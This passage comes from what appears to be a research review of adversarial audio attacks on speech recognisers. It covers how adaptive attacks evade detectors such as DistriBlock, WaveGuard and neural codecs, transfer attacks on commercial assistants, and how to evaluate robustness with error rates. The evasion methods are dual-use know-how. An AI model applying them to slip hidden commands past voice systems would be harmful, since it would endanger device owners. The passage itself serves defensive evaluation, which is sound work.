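| Entropy in three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Precision comparison did slightly worse than guessing, and ties probably explain why. If every attack scores zero and a share $b$ of benign recordings scores above zero, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1-b}{2}$$

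An AUROC of 0.47 to 0.48 corresponds to a $b$ of about 4% to 6%, which means that around five of the 100 benign recordings had transcripts that differed between formats, while none of the attacks did. With any threshold above zero, every alert would be a false alarm. To evade the detector, the attacker needed only 1 to 2.4 decibels more noise than in an ordinary attack.

DistriBlock kept some ability to separate attacks from benign speech, but its AUROC of 0.70 was far below the 0.95 or more it achieved against unaware attackers. Both combinations of the two methods did worse than DistriBlock alone, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.64.

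The defences did make evasion noisier. For one model, the attack on the three-format entropy detector lowered the signal-to-noise ratio to −0.54 decibels, so the noise in a typical frame had slightly more energy than the speech. Relative to the speech, the noise had about 90 times as much energy as in the ordinary attack on the same model.

The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 rounds of optimisation, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, so an attacker who ran more rounds might evade the defence with less noise than this.

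Results for DistriBlock also differ between papers. In Pizarro and colleagues' original tests, an adaptive attack on a German CTC model lowered the segmental signal-to-noise ratio from 20.6 to −12.1 decibels. In 2026, attacks on similar models still had ratios of about 15 decibels, although they didn't fool the detector as completely. The comparison is rough because the attacks and the scores they aimed to imitate were different, but it suggests that the amount of noise needed to evade detection depends on how well the attack is designed as well as on the defence.

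The original tests covered all seven recognisers. DistriBlock's classifiers averaged about 90% accuracy or more on targeted attacks before the attackers adapted to the defence, and 45% to 61% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. The added noise peaked 31 to 54 decibels below the peak of the speech in ordinary attacks, but only 5 to 18 decibels below it in adaptive ones. The researchers also tried other versions of the attack that kept the noise quieter, and DistriBlock still detected most of those.

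They then used the extra noise to detect the attacks. A second detector removed high frequencies and background noise from each recording, transcribed it again and compared the two transcripts. On average, it separated the adaptive attacks from benign speech with 88% to 97% accuracy. When the benign recordings contained ordinary background noise, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Accuracy was lowest on the Mandarin transformer, at 69% to 87%.

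The filter looks like a good second line of defence, but the attackers had prepared only for DistriBlock. A fully informed attacker would try to evade both defences at once. *WaveGuard* tested a filter-based comparison against adaptive attacks, and the comparison failed.

### WaveGuard's five alterations

*WaveGuard* reports adaptive attacks on all five of its alterations, using DeepSpeech and the same 100 recordings as its ordinary tests. The attacker knew everything about the defence and tried to make both the original and the altered audio produce the target phrase. For the two alterations that rebuild the speech, the experimenters repeated the attack with higher noise limits until detection failed.

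| Alteration | Peak noise below speech | Exact phrase from original audio | Exact phrase from altered audio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion, more noise | 23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
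| Mel inversion, most noise | 15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding, more noise | 23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Linear predictive coding, most noise | 16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Filtering, quantisation and down-sampling were 98.5% to 100% accurate at detecting the version of this attack designed without knowledge of the defence. Against the adaptive version, all three did worse than chance, and defeating the filter took barely more noise than attacking a recogniser with no defence. With quantisation, attacks usually looked less suspicious than benign speech (AUROC 0.11), because rounding changed the benign transcripts more than the attacker's.

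Mel inversion and linear predictive coding resisted these attacks much better. Both keep mainly the information that carries speech, so rebuilding the waveform tends to remove noise that doesn't resemble speech. To get past linear predictive coding, the attacker has to change the coding's description of the speaker's vocal tract, and therefore the speech sounds. At the first noise limit, the target phrase never survived either alteration, and most attacks failed to produce it exactly even from the original audio.

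Both defences failed only when the noise peaked about 15 to 17 decibels below the speech peak, a level that would be plainly audible. Under the loudest attack on mel inversion, only 31% of the altered recordings were transcribed as the exact target phrase. The rest came close enough to avoid suspicion, and the average CER to the target over all recordings was 8%.

In the tests of linear predictive coding, the attacker knew the exact random noise that the defence would use to rebuild the speech. If the defence drew new noise each time, the attacker would have to find a change to the audio that worked with many versions of the noise, which would probably be harder.

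*WaveGuard* argues that speech is harder to attack adaptively than images are, because an altered recording has to keep the right symbol at every step of the target phrase, while an altered picture only has to keep one wrong label. The results for mel inversion support this argument, but the results for filtering show that the added difficulty doesn't make every audio transformation an effective defence. All these tests used the same early recogniser, so the noise levels may not apply to newer ones.

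### Is audible noise a safeguard?

Pizarro and colleagues accept that attackers can evade their combined detectors, but argue that the resulting noise makes the attack "easily detectable by human hearing". The software then has to make the attack loud enough for a person to notice and stop, rather than flag the attack itself.

That could work when someone is near the device and paying attention. A person who hears a burst of noise from a video and then the front door unlocking may well realise that something is wrong. But by then the door is unlocked, and they would still have to connect the noise with the recogniser. Traffic, a poor phone line or a bad recording can also produce loud noise over speech.

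Often nobody is listening to the audio. An attacker can play it to a smart speaker in an empty house, or send it as a file to a service that transcribes thousands of recordings without human review. In both cases the recogniser still picks up the target phrase, and the noise does not change what happens next. Pizarro and colleagues raise this problem in the DistriBlock paper, noting that adversarial examples can still mislead the recogniser under an earlier defence that also forced attacks to be audible.

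The evidence that people would hear the noise comes from decibel measurements, which can disagree. In the original attack on the German recogniser, the segmental ratio suggests that the noise had about 16 times the energy of the speech in a typical frame, but the peak of the noise was 11 decibels below the peak of the speech. The gap probably arises because even moderate noise outweighs the near-silence in pauses and quiet sounds, which pulls the segmental average down. A listening test would give more direct evidence of what people notice.

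Noise is more useful as a safeguard if software measures it and acts on it. The operator could reject recordings in which the noise is nearly as strong as the speech, or run a second check like the one added to DistriBlock. But a strict limit would also reject ordinary speech recorded in cars, kitchens or busy streets. The attacker could also add the noise check to the attack's objective.

### Evading defences without aiming at them

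Some attacks get past defences they weren't designed to evade, because they change the sound in ways the defences weren't designed for. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) changed only the parts of the sound that louder frequencies mask, either removing them or raising them to just below the level at which people would hear them. This untargeted attack doesn't use the recogniser's internal scores, and *WaveGuard* was less effective at detecting it than at detecting two earlier attacks.

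#### Changing the features of speech

The feature-vocoder attack of Liao and colleagues (June 2026), which largely defeated adversarial training, goes further. Because it rebuilds the whole recording from altered speech features, it doesn't fit the assumption that an attack is the original waveform plus a little noise. The researchers computed it on an undefended small Whisper model and tested it on defended copies. AudioPure, one of the defences, uses a diffusion model to clean the audio. The table gives the WER to the truth in English, with an ordinary projected gradient descent attack for comparison:

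| Defence | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.6% |
| Four kinds of adversarial training | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 67.2–71.3% |

Against ordinary noise, AudioPure had worked about as well as adversarial training, but it gave almost no protection here either. The vocoder alone doesn't explain the errors, because speech rebuilt with no attempt to mislead the recogniser had a WER of only 6.6%.

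The attack did not need loud noise either. Ten volunteers compared original and attacked recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they transcribed the attacked speech, their WER was 5.47%. The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a phone microphone. In a small test with 100 utterances from three speakers, the recogniser's WER rose from 7.45% to 78.23%.

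This weakens the idea that getting past a defence always requires audible noise, but it isn't direct evidence against detectors. Liao and colleagues measured transcript accuracy but not how often a detector would have flagged the recordings, so *WaveGuard*'s comparison of transcripts might still have exposed the attack. The tests also show only that this untargeted attack can ruin a transcript, not that it could insert a chosen command.

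#### Predicting the next words

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech has to act before hearing all of it. Xie and colleagues (June 2026) gave the attacker a language model that predicts the next words from a transcript of the first few seconds. A second network uses this prediction and the sound so far to produce three seconds of noise, which must stay at least 20 decibels below the speech.

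On a CTC model, the attack raised the corpus WER from about 2% to 35.6% when the attacker heard one second of speech and reacted instantly. The same network without text reached 15.2%. But producing the noise took 0.6 seconds on average, so the 35.6% overstates what the system could do against live speech. With a half-second delay after the same one second of speech, the attack reached 16.3%, compared with 19.6% without text. When the attacker listened for longer first, using text raised the WER by 2 to 6 percentage points at this delay.

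It's also unclear why the text helps. Accurate prediction can't be the whole explanation, because when the attacker reacted instantly, the attack was weaker with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming speech than with the predicted words.

Xie and colleagues report no detector or other added defence in their main experiments and leave adaptive defenders to future work, so their attack's success is little evidence of how it would fare against the defences described here. The attack transferred to another CTC model, where it reached a WER of up to 19%, but not to a small Whisper model.

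#### Starting from a public model

In *TransferBreaker* (October 2026), attacks computed on a public recogniser worked on privately fine-tuned versions of it without any queries to those versions, even after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Defences that process the audio before recognition often failed to stop the attacks, and some made ordinary transcription worse.

The paper also considers an attacker who knows how a company trained its defence. This attacker trains the public model in the same way, using different speech, and uses the resulting copy to compute the noise. Training the defence on the public model's attacks gave only limited protection against this, even with the penalty on changes to the internal representation. Adding the training attacks that use both models' gradients made the defence considerably stronger against such attackers. It also made the defence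 somewhat weaker against simple attacks from the public model, though the penalty partly made up for this.

### Commercial assistants

In most of these experiments, the attacker had the recogniser itself or a public model related to it. Makers of commercial voice assistants usually publish neither, so attacks on these assistants mostly depend on transfer from other models.

In the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, gradient-based adversarial examples made for one speech recognition model almost never worked on another. Xie and colleagues cite work from 2022 that found targeted attacks of this kind unlikely to transfer between real-world systems. On this evidence, many published attacks would fail against a commercial assistant even if it had no detector.

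One exception is Devil's Whisper, the attack hidden in music, which worked on commercial assistants, although in tests the result depended heavily on the playback volume, the distance to the device and the brand of loudspeaker. Another is Wu and Rajan's untargeted attack, which they report also worked on Google's cloud recogniser.

The survey is six years old and doesn't settle the case of a company that builds its product on a public model. *TransferBreaker* shows that untargeted attacks can transfer easily in that situation. Keeping the finished recogniser private offers little protection, because the attacker can download the model it came from.

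## What error rates capture and miss about robustness

WER measures how much a transcript differs from a reference, which is usually enough when the difference is large. If an attack raises a recogniser's WER against the true transcript from 5% to 95%, for example, the transcript no longer conveys what the speaker said. WER is less reliable when two defences have similar rates, when researchers scored them under different rules, or when one word matters more than the rest.

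### When two rates are comparable

WERs are comparable between systems if they come from the same recordings, reference texts and scoring rules. The choice of recordings can affect WER more than the choice of recogniser. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on three collections of English speech. On LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings, Wav2Vec2 had a WER of 1.79%, about half that of a small Whisper model (3.50%). On mobile recordings of US speakers, Wav2Vec2 had a WER of 32.15% and the same Whisper model 11.51%. Many attack experiments use LibriSpeech, so their benign error rates are probably lower than most users would get.

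The scoring rules include text normalisation, which removes differences in spelling and layout before the program counts errors. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, normalised transcripts of medical conversations by writing numbers as words, replacing hyphens with spaces, and removing capitals and punctuation. When they also removed fillers such as "um", 20 of their 298 faulty transcripts had no errors left.

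Without such rules, "unlock door 22" has a WER of 50% against "unlock door twenty two", although the recogniser got every word right. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that neglecting numbers alone can change the WER by up to 2%, enough to mislead a comparison between systems. A change that small hardly matters when the WER under attack is 95%, but some defences raise the WER on ordinary users' speech by only a point or two, and it could hide that increase or create the appearance of one.

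Too much normalisation can also make a correct transcript look wrong. *Preference-ASR* (2026) points out that if a user asks for numerals and the recogniser writes "22nd", a standard program converts this to "twenty second" and penalises it. No set of rules suits every use, so researchers need to publish theirs and apply them equally to the reference transcript, the target phrase and every recogniser output.

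### Benign errors and the size of the noise

A WER of 38% under attack is a serious failure for a recogniser whose WER is normally 5%, but a minor one if it is normally 35%. *SoundBreak* (2026) therefore reports both the WER on attacked audio and its increase over the WER on clean audio. A test of a defence also needs the WER on clean audio with the defence switched on, because the defence may harm recognition of ordinary speech more than it helps against attacks.

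The size of the perturbation matters just as much. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* reports untargeted attacks on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings at five noise limits. Each limit caps the noise added to any single audio sample, on a scale where the loudest sample of speech is 1. The table gives the results for the undefended base version of Whisper, which had a WER of 5.25% on clean audio.

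| Noise limit | Noise peak below speech peak | WER, random noise | WER, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | at least 80 dB | 5.28% | 6.75% |
| 0.001 | at least 60 dB | 5.21% | 38.46% |
| 0.005 | at least 46 dB | 5.51% | 76.78% |
| 0.01 | at least 40 dB | 5.60% | 82.09% |
| 0.02 | at least 34 dB | 6.14% | 95.52% |

The attack's WER means little unless the limit is known, because the same attack is almost harmless at one limit and ruinous at another. The random noise serves as a control. At the highest limit, random noise lowered PESQ, an automatic estimate of sound quality, from 4.64 to 1.63, and the attack lowered it to 1.59. By this estimate, the two degraded the sound about equally, but only the attack ruined the transcripts.

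The size of the noise also matters when a defence fails, as MP3 compression did in Olivier and Raj's tests, because the attacker may still have needed much louder noise. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) measures attack success and the audibility of the perturbation separately.

### Equal rates, unequal harm

Suppose a user says "do not unlock the door". WER weights the five words equally, and CER the 22 characters, counting spaces:

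| Transcript | WER | CER | Effect on the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| do unlock the door | 20% | 18% | Reversed |
| do not lock the door | 20% | 9% | Reversed |
| do not unlock a door | 20% | 14% | None |
| don't unlock the door | 40% | 9% | None |

The transcript with the highest WER is harmless, and CER doesn't separate the dangerous transcripts from the harmless ones either. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), which tests attacks on recognisers and on language models that accept audio, interprets a higher WER as more severe corruption of meaning. This is fair when the rates are far apart, but not in cases like these.

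Ellis and colleagues tested whether word error rate (WER) reflects the clinical impact of transcription errors. Two clinicians compared accurate and automatic transcripts of what patients said, and judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. They labelled the effect as no change, a change with minimal clinical impact, or a change with significant impact. The rank correlation between WER and their final labels was only 0.21, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample excluded error-free transcripts, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.

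In one conversation, a doctor asked a patient with breathing difficulties about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient began the answer with "Not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so". The WER for the whole answer was 12%, yet the clinicians rated the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", and the recogniser wrote "it's sitting fine actually". That answer had a WER of 33% and no clinical impact.

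An average word error rate (WER) also doesn't show how errors are distributed among recordings. Suppose two defences each process 100 five-word commands. The first gets one word wrong in every transcript, while the second gets 80 transcripts perfect and every word wrong in the other 20. Both make 100 errors in 500 words, for a WER of 20%, but the sentence error rate (SER) is 100% for the first and 20% for the second.

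Neither rate is enough to show which defence is better. If the first defence always turns "the" into "a", the device can still carry out all 100 commands, compared with 80 for the second. If the first defence always gets the name of the appliance wrong instead, the device may carry out none.

### A few runaway transcripts

One very bad transcript can make the WER high even when most transcripts are correct. If a recogniser transcribes 99 of the 100 commands perfectly but adds 200 extra words to the last, the WER is 40%, twice that of either defence above, while the SER is only 1%.

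*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports such transcripts, in which a single clip can produce hundreds of copies of one token. In a test on 1,440 clips that each repeated a sound unit a known number of times, the worst 5% of transcripts from Whisper's turbo version contained at least 18 times too many repeats.

Insertions can even reverse a ranking. On Indian-accented speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that the large version of Whisper had a higher WER than the small one, although it transcribed more of the spoken words correctly:

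| Whisper version | Words replaced | Words inserted | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.92% | 3.22% | 17.6% |
| Large | 8.32% | 9.62% | 19.0% |

About 43% of the large version's insertions came from repetition loops. In one case, a sentence about an officer named Boyd became "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. When the researchers silenced parts of the audio, loops made up 86% of the 51,797 words that Whisper inserted.

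*TransferBreaker* reports that attacks can trigger such loops too. In the codec study, an attack on MP3-compressed recordings gave Whisper a WER of 104.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±17.20 points. With Opus compression, the WER was 32.57% and the interval was ±2.11 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a few extremely long transcripts would widen the MP3 interval.

The number of runaway words also depends on decoding settings unrelated to the attack. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first measured a CER of 103.57% for a small Whisper model on speech affected by dysarthria. The recordings averaged 2.4 seconds, but the model could output up to 200 tokens for each. Blocking repeated phrases, using beam search and limiting the output according to the length of the recording together lowered the CER by 26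 points. Models already adapted to such speech improved by less than 5 points.

A defence could therefore seem to make a recogniser far more robust merely by stopping it from repeating text in a loop, without recovering any of the speaker's words. To rule this out, researchers can use the same decoding settings with and without the defence, and report insertions separately, as *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) does. The median of the per-recording WERs also helps, because a few extreme transcripts hardly affect it.

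WER is undefined when nobody speaks, because the reference contains no words. In the hallucination study, three versions of Whisper produced text for all 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds without speech. For an attack hidden in instrumental music, WER against the true transcript is also undefined, so a tester can measure the attack only against the target phrase.

### What ACE's 87.9% means

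Spectrum-reduction attacks, such as Kenansville, remove the weakest frequencies from speech. People can still understand the words, but a recogniser often transcribes them wrongly. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2023) proposes a front-end defence called ACE, which estimates the missing frequencies from their neighbours and adds faint noise. The paper reports that ACE removes up to 87.9% of the errors these attacks cause.

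The percentage comes from a ratio that excludes the errors the recogniser makes on benign audio:

$$\text{reduction ratio} = \frac{E_a - E_p}{E_a - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the error rate on benign audio, $E_a$ the rate under attack and $E_p$ the rate after ACE has processed the attacked audio. The 87.9% is based on the character error rate (CER), not the word error rate. For recordings from VCTK, a collection of English speech in many accents, the attack raised DeepSpeech's CER from 37.5% to 70.5%, and ACE lowered it to 41.5%. ACE therefore removed 29 of the 33 percentage points that the attack had added.

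The WER for the same test fell from 89.7% to 57.1%. This reduction can correctly be stated as 32.6 percentage points, 36.3% of the WER under attack, or 79.5% of the increase the attack caused. None of these figures shows that the recogniser still made more than one error for every two spoken words.

The table compares the four main tests. TIMIT is another collection of read English. The attacks remove 85% of the frequency components from the audio, one speech sound (phoneme) or one word at a time.

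| Recordings and attack | Benign WER | WER under attack | WER with ACE | Points removed | Reduction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK, by phoneme | 48.7% | 89.7% | 57.1% | 32.6 | 79.5% |
| VCTK, by word | 48.7% | 88.5% | 68.6% | 19.9 | 50.0% |
| TIMIT, by phoneme | 21.7% | 59.7% | 31.4% | 28.3 | 74.5% |
| TIMIT, by word | 21.7% | 79.4% | 56.8% | 22.6 | 39.2% |

ACE achieved its best reduction ratio on VCTK with the phoneme attack. The TIMIT transcripts under the same attack had little more than half as many errors per word, so a user would much prefer them. The ratio is useful for judging how much of the attack's damage the defence undoes, but the final WER is needed to judge whether the transcript is usable.

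The headline figure is also the best of eight ratios, since Wang and colleagues calculated one for WER and one for CER in each test. The lowest was 39.2%, so a summary that gives only the maximum hides how much the result depends on the attack.

Relative figures can mislead in the same way when researchers compare groups of speakers. Of the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers, 8.45%, but also the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers, because its WER for white speakers was only 2.79%. Wav2Vec2 had the smallest relative gap, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting absolute and relative figures together, which makes as much sense for evaluating defences.

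### Does the best defence stay the best?

A ranking of defences may hold for only one attack. The codec study is a good test of this because it applies several attacks to the same kind of defence. A codec compresses audio and then rebuilds it, which may discard the adversarial noise. This is a front-end defence, but any ranking of defences could depend on the attack.

A neural codec converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each additional codebook encodes what the previous ones missed. Adding codebooks therefore preserves more of the speech, but it may also preserve the attack.

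The first attack in the table does not account for the codec. The second is adaptive, but it calculates gradients as though the codec returned the audio unchanged. The figures are word error rates (WERs) measured against the correct transcripts. EnCodec, DAC and Mimi are neural codecs.

| Codec | Wav2Vec2, attack ignores codec, limit 0.001 | Whisper, attack ignores codec, limit 0.001 | Whisper, adaptive, limit 0.005 | Whisper, adaptive, limit 0.01 |
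|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.06% | 38.46% | – | – |
| MP3 | 17.51% | 19.59% | 59.15% | 104.69% |
| Opus | 16.66% | 19.22% | 21.87% | 32.57% |
| EnCodec | 5.67% | 10.53% | 7.10% | 11.15% |
| DAC | 6.28% | 11.07% | 7.03% | 8.70% |
| Mimi | 5.17% | 8.94% | 7.04% | 10.77% |

A defence's effect on WER depends on the recogniser. MP3 compression halved Whisper's WER under the first attack but raised Wav2Vec2's from 10.06% to 17.51%, so Wav2Vec2 would have done better with no defence.

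The attack also affects how defences compare. With Whisper, MP3 and Opus performed equally well against the first attack, but MP3 was far worse against the adaptive one. Mimi had the lowest WER in the first Whisper test and DAC had the lowest in the last, where their confidence intervals overlap slightly. These changes can't be attributed to the type of attack alone, because the adaptive tests used louder noise and 500 recordings instead of 1,000.

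The adaptive results for the neural codecs also look suspicious. At a noise limit of 0.005, the attacker knew about the codec and could add five times as much noise as in the first attack, yet Whisper made fewer errors. A competent attacker with those advantages should do at least as well. The paper's measurements show that this attack made little progress towards its objective.

The researchers therefore tried a better approximation. While computing the attack, they replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted mixture of all the entries:

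$$w_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\!\big(-\lVert r-e_\ell\rVert_2^2/\tau\big)}$$

Here $r$ is the list of numbers to encode, $e_j$ is a codebook entry and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights change smoothly with the audio, so they provide a useful gradient. As $\tau$ falls, almost all the weight falls on the nearest entry and the mixture approaches the codec's real behaviour.

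This attack generally caused the highest error rates of the three. An intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest WER against the attack that ignored the codec, but that advantage largely disappeared against the new attack, where WER mostly fell or levelled off as the codec used more codebooks. An operator who chose the number of codebooks from the first test could therefore have picked a setting that worked poorly against the new attack.

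The new attack works only on codebooks, so it doesn't show whether neural codecs would still beat MP3 and Opus if each faced the strongest attack available. The study leaves targeted attacks to future work.

### Alternatives to word error rate

SER and the share of attacks that produce the exact target phrase are easy to interpret, but both treat a near miss as a complete miss. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, changing the numerical precision left such near misses. An assistant that tolerates small transcription errors might still open the door if the transcript were "open the front bore now".

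*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as successful if its output is close enough in meaning to the target. It sets the threshold using similarity scores for paraphrases generated by a language model, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you". This suits translation, where many wordings are acceptable, but it is riskier for commands, because a sentence and its negation may also have similar scores.

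For a voice assistant, the most direct measure is command success. A tester passes each transcript to the program that acts on it and counts how often the device does what the user asked and how often it does what the attacker wanted. A missed "not" therefore counts more than a missed "the", because it is more likely to change what the device does. But the result applies only to that program and may change with its next update. The measure also doesn't work for dictation or captions.

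#### Comparing the measures with readers' judgements

Other measures are meant to score meaning directly. SemDist converts the reference transcript and the system's output into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures the difference in direction between the two lists. Researchers can also use a large language model to choose the better of two transcripts.

Two studies from 2026 compare these measures with WER. In Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, the data are judgements by French readers, who saw the correct text and two faulty transcripts and chose the better one. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, collected similar judgements on 1,000 pairs of English transcripts. The table shows how often each measure favoured the transcript that readers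 had chosen unanimously:

| Measure | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 75.5% |
| CER | 77% | 86.3% |
| Best SemDist version | 90% | Not significantly better than CER |
| Best language-model judge | 94% | Not tested |

Ties partly explain WER's result in French. Both transcripts had the same WER in 23% of the comparisons, so the wrong one had the lower WER in only about 14%. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) attributes such ties to the coarse scale of WER and CER. Averages over many recordings rarely tie exactly, so this weakness matters less when researchers compare whole systems.

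Meaning-based scores did less well on the medical transcripts. The best of them had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the clinicians' labels, twice that of WER but modest. All 28 automatic measures gave the dangerous "not so" transcript a better score than the harmless "sitting fine" one.

Ellis and colleagues then used some of the clinicians' labels to refine the instructions for a language-model judge. On 50 other cases, the judge matched the final labels 90% of the time, while the two clinicians' first judgements matched 94% and 80%. This is promising, but with only 50 cases, the confidence interval is 82% to 96%.

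All three comparisons used ordinary recognition errors. A targeted attack produces fluent text with an unrelated meaning, so the measures might rank differently on adversarial audio.

#### The case for keeping WER

Anyone with the same texts and scoring rules can reproduce a WER, whereas a language-model judge may score the same texts differently after an update or a change in its instructions. WER is also easier to interpret. A rate of 20% means one error for every five reference words, while a similarity score of 0.75 has no such simple interpretation, as Bañeras-Roux and colleagues acknowledge. Most published tests of attacks use WER, so dropping it would make new defences hard to compare with old ones.

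Sharma and colleagues recommend making CER the default measure, with a meaning-based score as a check. The choice of measure can change the ranking of recognisers with similar scores. In their tests, one recogniser had a lower WER than another (3.10% against 3.28%) but a higher CER (1.26% against 0.97%). When evaluating attacks, CER is worth adding where near misses matter, but it has the same difficulty with negation. Where a single wrong word can cause serious harm, a test of command success, or a judge checked against experts, would be more informative.

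### The smallest useful set of figures

A reader can judge most defences from one small table. The figures here are invented:

| | No attack | Attack unaware of the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER to the truth, no defence | 5% | 95% | – |
| WER to the truth, with defence | 6% | 20% | 70% |
| Target phrase produced, with defence | – | 1% | 30% |
| Speech level above noise | – | 30 dB | 18 dB |

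This defence adds one error per hundred words for ordinary users. It works well against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know about it can still make most of the transcript wrong, and gets the system to output the target phrase in three attempts out of ten, but has to add noise that is 12 decibels louder.

The third row is unnecessary for an untargeted attack. For a voice assistant, the share of attacks in which the device carries out the attacker's command is more informative than the share that produce the exact phrase. For a detector that leaves the transcript unchanged, the table should report the share of recordings flagged in each column instead of the WER with the defence. The share in the first column is the false alarm rate, which largely determines what proportion of alerts are genuine when attacks are rare.

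The table also needs a short note giving the number of recordings, the confidence intervals, the normalisation rules, the decoding settings and whether the WER is pooled or averaged. If any WER is near or above 100%, the note should report insertions separately, so readers can tell whether the recogniser failed to transcribe the speaker's words in most recordings or added many extra words in a few.
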